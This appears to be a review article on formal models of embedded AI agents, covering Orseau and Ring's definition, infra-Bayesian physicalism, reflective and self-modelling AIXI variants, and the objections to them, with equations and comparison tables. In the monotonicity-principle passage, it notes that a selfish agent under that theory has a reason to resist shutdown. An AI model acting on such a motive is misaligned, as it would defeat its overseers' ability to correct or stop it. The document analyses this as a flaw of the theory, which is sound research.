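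Game theorists usually test for a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. That test doesn't suit players who expect others to change with them. In a "subjective embedded equilibrium", each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to everyone else's. An "embedded equilibrium" also requires the agents to use a common method for judging what would happen if one of them acted differently. The paper proves that in repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium and, under additional conditions, to an embedded equilibrium. In more general environments, where agents see only part of what happens, they converge to a weaker, correlated version of the subjective embedded equilibrium.

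The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Predictions become accurate for the actions agents take, but beliefs about actions they never take may go untested. An agent that believes defecting would reveal a universe full of defectors will keep cooperating and never find out whether it was right. Another agent may be equally convinced that cooperation is hopeless and never try it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can keep AIXI from testing its beliefs in the same way, and linked beliefs give a prior more ways to have this effect.

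### Scoring an agent by the computations the world runs

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, stopped using histories of actions and percepts as the basic description of the world. To predict a camera's pixels from the laws of physics, an agent needs an extra rule for locating the camera in the universe. Kosoy and Appel argue that such rules make hypotheses more complicated and favour the observer's point of view. An agent that relies on them might take seriously the possibility that covering its camera will change the laws of physics.

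In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and about what programs output. The agent has to be uncertain about those outputs, because the theory counts a program as running if the physical state carries information about its result. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a certain program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions differ by 0.7, and one of the theorems implies that the program runs with probability at least 0.7. This is only a lower bound, because a closer look at the physics might reveal further traces of the result. The bridge transform is the operation that derives from a hypothesis which programs are running. With ordinary probabilities, practically every program would count as running, so the theory uses sets of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one.

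The agent's loss depends on which computations the world runs and what they output. For a selfish agent, the relevant computations are those of its own code on the histories it experiences. If the world runs two copies, with losses of 0.3 and 0.8, the loss is 0.3, because the better-off copy decides. If a single copy stops early, the theory assumes the worst way in which its life could have continued. The score of an agent with code $G$ and policy $G^*$ is

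$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L(\pi)\le L(G^*)\big],$$

where $L$ is the expected loss and $\xi$ is now a distribution over policies. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the agent scores 10 bits. There is no obvious "physicalist AIXI" with the highest score, since the score isn't defined for uncomputable agents. Kosoy and Appel expect that computable agents can have arbitrarily high scores, but they didn't prove it.

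Orseau and Ring compare strings that programmers might write into a particular place, and measure utility through a window on the world. The physicalist agent isn't tied to a particular place. Evaluating a policy means supposing that the agent's code follows it wherever the world runs that code, including in other people's simulations. In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, only a heart in the actual grid counts, whereas a physicalist agent that wants gliders would also be satisfied by a computer simulating a grid full of them.

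Kosoy and Appel restore a protection that Orseau and Ring removed. Their agent is responsible only for what it does after histories it really experienced, not for what copies with false memories do. They argue that learning is impossible if an agent can't trust its memory. This condition is reasonable for a theory of learning, but it leaves out agents with altered memories.

The theory also has an odd consequence, called the monotonicity principle, that running more computations in the world can never increase the loss. For an agent that can experience only a red room or a green room, a world with both experiences must be at least as good as a world with one, and a world with neither must be the worst. No world can then be worse than nothing, although people can easily imagine one that is. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down.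 In a later review of the post, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform exists and behaves sensibly when a hypothesis becomes more detailed. They also proved that their theory gives the same losses as the standard model in ordinary cases where nothing else simulates the agent. They have no theorem about whether the agent learns or how fast.

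| Model | What does the agent have beliefs about? | Where does its own computation appear? | What is proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedded agent (Orseau and Ring, 2012) | The definition gives it none; $\rho$ describes how its bits will change | In the environment, which runs it | A best initial program exists for each length limit |
| Self-modelling agent (Hibbard, 2014) | Observations, and the values that follow its own actions | Only through its effect on those values | It is finitely computable; nothing about how well it does |
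| Reflective AIXI (MIRI, 2015) | Environments that may contain agents like itself | Outside the environment, with a reflective oracle | Its hypotheses include worlds with other reflective AIXIs; it has a limit-computable version |
| Self-AIXI (2023) | Environments and, separately, its own policy | Outside the environment; it predicts its own actions | It converges to AIXI if it can learn to predict its own policy |
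| Joint AIXI (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) | The whole sequence of actions and percepts | Outside its hypotheses, which can't contain it | It can fail to learn a trivial environment; a rescaled version learns all deterministic ones |
| MUPI (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025) | Universes that include its own policy | In the universe as probabilities of actions, at no cost in time | Its predictions converge, and groups of such agents approach subjective embedded equilibria |
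| Physicalist agent (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) | Physical states and the outputs of programs | Wherever the world runs its code | It agrees with the standard model in ordinary cases; no guarantee of learning |

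## Why the space-time embedded definition has been hard to build on

Most later models restore something that Orseau and Ring had removed, usually a channel for actions and percepts. Four objections to the 2012 definition help explain why. Orseau answered early versions of some of them in his 2013 interview.

### Nearly everything depends on ρ and u

The final equation is an expected sum, maximized over programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Which programs are better depends entirely on the distribution $\rho$, the utility function $u$ and the weights on future steps. Orseau and Ring leave all three to the user and admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Their main observation about our own universe is that it allows intelligent agents to persist for a long time, partly because their skulls protect them.

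Hibbard called the 2012 framework elegant and liked that it can express any way of embedding an agent. But he pointed out that it has no formula like the one his own agents use to infer a distribution from their observations, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. He concluded that it was not the basis of a solution.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, reached a similar verdict from a different problem. Ray Solomonoff had defined an ideal predictor for a world that doesn't contain the predictor. Soares wanted an equally precise problem for a predictor that its own universe computes, which he called naturalized induction, and he listed three open questions:

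1. Which environments should count? Most computable worlds don't contain the algorithm under test, and it is hard to define what it means for a world to contain one. The set must also include the real world, even if present-day physics is wrong.
2. How should one score the algorithm in a given environment? For example, it is unclear whether it should get credit for building new sensors, or for making its surroundings easier to predict.
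3. How should one weight the environments? Simpler ones should count for more, but nobody has defined simplicity for "possible realities".

Orseau and Ring's definition avoids much of the first question by writing the program into a designated place, and it answers the second with a utility function. It leaves the third to whoever supplies $\rho$. Soares's only criticism, made in a footnote, is that $\rho$ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so the definition does little to explain how to form them.

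The utility function is also hard to specify. Soares imagines scoring an agent by how much diamond it makes, measured as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. To apply this score to a model of the world, the programmers have to identify which parts of the model are atoms. If the model is based on quantum mechanics, it may contain nothing that exactly matches their idea of an atom. Orseau and Ring let the utility function depend on the whole environment, but the programmers still have to identify the diamond in it.

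The best reply to this first objection is that the standard theory also depends on a prior that nobody can fully justify. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective, so anyone who rejects a free choice of prior must reject that score too. But the standard theory at least includes a recipe for the prior and a rule for updating it, while Orseau and Ring give no method for adding human knowledge to theirs. The reply also doesn't make $\rho$ any easier to find.

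### Learning results need an interface

Learning theorists often measure a learner by its regret, the difference between the reward it earned and what the best policy would have earned in the same environment. A typical theorem states that the average regret per step goes to zero. The proof requires actions to compare, observations to learn from, and a learner that can still change its behaviour after it has learned something. The space-time embedded definition guarantees none of these. Once someone has chosen $\pi_1$, the environment may alter or delete the learner.

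One can still bound the loss from choosing the wrong $\pi_1$. Suppose that $\rho$ is a mixture in which the true world has weight $w$, and that all values lie between 0 and 1. If the selected program does worse in the true world than the best program for that world, it must make up for this in the other worlds, where it can gain at most 1. Therefore

$$w\cdot\text{loss}\le 1-w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{loss}\le\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

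For $w=0.9$ the loss is at most 1/9, but for $w=0.5$ the bound is 1, which is useless. Unlike ordinary regret bounds, this one does not improve as the learner collects data, because it depends only on how much weight the programmers gave the true world at the start.

Standard convergence results usually also assume a grain of truth. Without one, the learner's probabilities may oscillate forever and its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, as Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent smaller than its world can't store an exact model of that world, so it can't rely on this assumption. The difficulty therefore affects any theory of embedded agents.

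Soares illustrated the value of an interface with two ways of running AIXItl on a robot in Botworld. In the first, AIXItl writes only to the robot's output register. The robot's behavior then matches the theory, but it can't change its own program, so it fails in games that require this. In the second, AIXItl writes to the registers that hold the program. It can now rewrite itself, but after one step it may no longer be AIXItl. Soares remarked that many useful things can be said about AIXI, such as that its model of the environment becomes more accurate with more input. But one can't even be sure that the next version of an agent that chooses its own new code will have a model of the environment.

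One participant in the discussion expected the second robot to replace itself with something useless before it had learned enough to protect itself. Another proposed a compromise:

1. AIXItl outputs a complete program, in a language in which every program eventually stops.
2. A fixed outer program saves a backup of AIXItl and runs the new program, which has no access to the backup.
3. When the new program stops, the outer program restores AIXItl.

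This gives AIXItl a standard interface in which every action is a program, and the robot can still rewrite its code. But AIXItl has no control over the backup and doesn't account for the possibility that it might die. Its guarantees hold only while nothing interferes with the backup, and in Orseau and Ring's model the environment can interfere with anything, including the backup.

Orseau and Ring acknowledged part of this objection, writing that for narrow AI their framework might look like a step backward from bounded optimality because reasoning about an agent's actions becomes less explicit. Orseau told Muehlhauser in an interview that they had wanted a framework closer to the real world, rather than one with easy proofs and simple algorithms. He blamed any resulting difficulty on the real world, not the framework.

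This is a good answer to the complaint that the definition is too hard to use. The world may be that hard, and a model that left out that difficulty would be misleading. But it doesn't help a theorist decide what to prove. A more practical answer is to add assumptions to the general framework and study special cases. *The World Is Bigger!* does something similar in its own model by placing a condition on an automaton's input cells.

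### A choice made from outside the world

Somebody carrying out the maximisation in the definition would have to compare the futures of all programs up to a certain length. Demski and Garrabrant describe this person as a sort of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. They object that embedded agents can't step outside the universe to think about how to think.

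In a game from Soares's paper, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can take all ten by cracking the box, which requires a very large amount of computation (reversing a hash, a function that is easy to calculate but hard to undo). A thermometer in the box measures the heat from the agent, and the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. No environment in the Legg–Hutter score can represent this game, because those environments receive the agent's actions but not the heat of its computation. The outside view makes the game easy to represent, but it doesn't specify which part of the environment is the agent or what its options are. Soares asks how one could locate the agent in such an environment and identify the actions that it "could have taken".

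Orseau and Ring's definition stipulates the answers to both questions. The agent is whatever the programmers write into the designated memory, and the alternatives are the other programs they could have written there. A program that takes one prize without working on the hash gets 1, and a program that overheats while working on it gets 0. But if $\rho$ describes one particular box and $\tilde l$ is large enough, the best program already contains the solution and gets 10. Finding that program may require the same intensive computation, but the definition leaves it out because the search takes place outside the world.

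An agent inside the world can't simply run a smaller version of the search. Soares considers a predictor that examines every environment that has a description shorter than $l$ and runs for at most $t$ steps per turn. Examining them all takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn, so the world that contains it must also take more than $t$ steps per turn. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to its own existence.

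An agent that reasons about itself can also get into trouble with a choice that is trivial from outside. In the five-and-ten problem, which *Embedded Agency* discusses, an agent can take \$5 or \$10 and cares only about money. Somebody outside compares a program that takes \$5 with one that takes \$10 and picks the second. Now suppose that the agent knows its own code and searches for a proof of the statement "taking \$5 yields 5, and taking \$10 yields 0". It takes \$5 if it finds a proof and \$10 otherwise. The argument goes as follows:

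1. If a proof exists, the agent finds it and takes \$5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of the statement is true. The second half is also true, because in logic "if the agent takes \$10, it gets 0" counts as true when the agent doesn't take \$10.
3. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes \$5.

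Demski and Garrabrant suspect that such problems look easy from outside because we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole for the agent. They consider making this division most of the work. In Orseau and Ring's definition, the hole is the memory reserved for $\pi_1$.

They divide the difficulty of being an embedded agent into four subproblems, which they regard as closely entangled. For each one, the 2012 definition can score the results without describing how an agent would get them:

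| Subproblem | What must the agent work out? | How does the 2012 definition avoid the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | What would happen if it acted differently | Somebody outside compares different initial programs |
| Embedded world-models | How to model a world larger than itself | The complete model is $\rho$, which the agent need not contain |
| Robust delegation | How to build a more intelligent successor that it can trust, despite the Löbian obstacle | $\rho$ covers every successor, and $u$ scores the outcome |
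| Subsystem alignment | How to keep its own parts from working against it | Internal conflict matters only if it lowers the score |

Orseau and Ring saw an advantage in this. They wrote that their framework gets around the problem of self-reference, because the best program will deal with it as much as is optimal in its environment.

One can also reply that a standard doesn't have to be a procedure. Nobody can run AIXI either, and Demski and Garrabrant say that the answers they are looking for don't need to be runnable. Soares's footnote describes the definition as characterising the problem people face when they implement an embedded agent, which seems the right way to read it. The definition states what programmers want from their first program, but doesn't explain how that program, or the programmers themselves, should reason from inside the world.

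### Stones and lookup tables

The definition gives a score to any string of bits, including one that never computes anything. In the two-bit world, such a string scored highest. This is unsatisfactory to anyone who expects a theory of intelligence to distinguish minds from inert objects.

Orseau replies that the standard framework also allows stones. This is true, but the Legg–Hutter score usually puts a stone well below the top because the score covers environments that demand many different responses. In the embedded model, a stone may be the best choice if $\rho$ describes a quiet world. Programs that learn and react would do better under a more varied $\rho$, so how well the definition separates minds from stones depends on $\rho$, which was also the subject of the first objection.

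Orseau and Ring's definition excludes large lookup tables but can allow small ones. Suppose a task requires the right response to every possible sequence of 20 yes-or-no observations. A table of responses needs $2^{20}$ entries, or about a million, while a rule that produces the same responses might take 500 bits. The two have the same Legg–Hutter score because they behave identically. If $\tilde l$ is 1,000, Orseau and Ring's definition excludes the table and allows the rule. But in a narrow world a very short table may be enough, like the stored solution to the box of prizes.

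Orseau's other answer, that an intelligent program might split into parts on many machines, is a good reason not to build a fixed boundary into the definition. But someone who wants to prove theorems can still start with programs that stay on one computer, and the general definition covers that case but doesn't help with it.

### How later authors used the definition

Six later works discuss the definition and use it quite differently. Hibbard restated the equation but then developed his self-modelling agents instead. Soares mentioned it in the footnote about $\rho$, and Demski and Garrabrant discussed it in two sentences. Wyeth and Hutter described it as related work and said it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but their own theorems are about sequences of actions and percepts.

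Fallenstein and Soares studied a variant of the framework in 2014, but their results about proofs and trust use a separate observation and action, an interface that the space-time embedded definition had removed.

Leuenberger comes closest to using the equation as a tool. He keeps the expected sum, uses a universal prior for $\rho$, and updates it on the agent's present mind-state $a$. With a universal discount, the value of being in state $a$ becomes

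$$V(a)=\sum_b w(b\mid a)\,u(b),\qquad w(b\mid a)\approx 2^{-K(b\mid a)},$$

where $K(b\mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $a$ into $b$, and the approximation ignores constant factors. If one mind-state takes 10 bits to describe given $a$ and another takes 13, the agent should give the first about eight times as much weight. Some steps of the derivation use a loose notion of similarity whose properties Leuenberger leaves to future research. The derivation also has no maximum over initial programs, so it uses the definition's way of valuing a future but not its way of selecting an agent.

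In these six works, the full definition has served mainly as motivation, a starting point or a contrast, though six works are too few to show that nobody has proved a theorem with it. Orseau and Ring had hoped for an equation whose solution might lead to real intelligent machines. In the interview, Orseau also claimed, more modestly, that the framework at least helps people remember that the real world differs from textbook simplifications. The six works support that claim better than the original hope.
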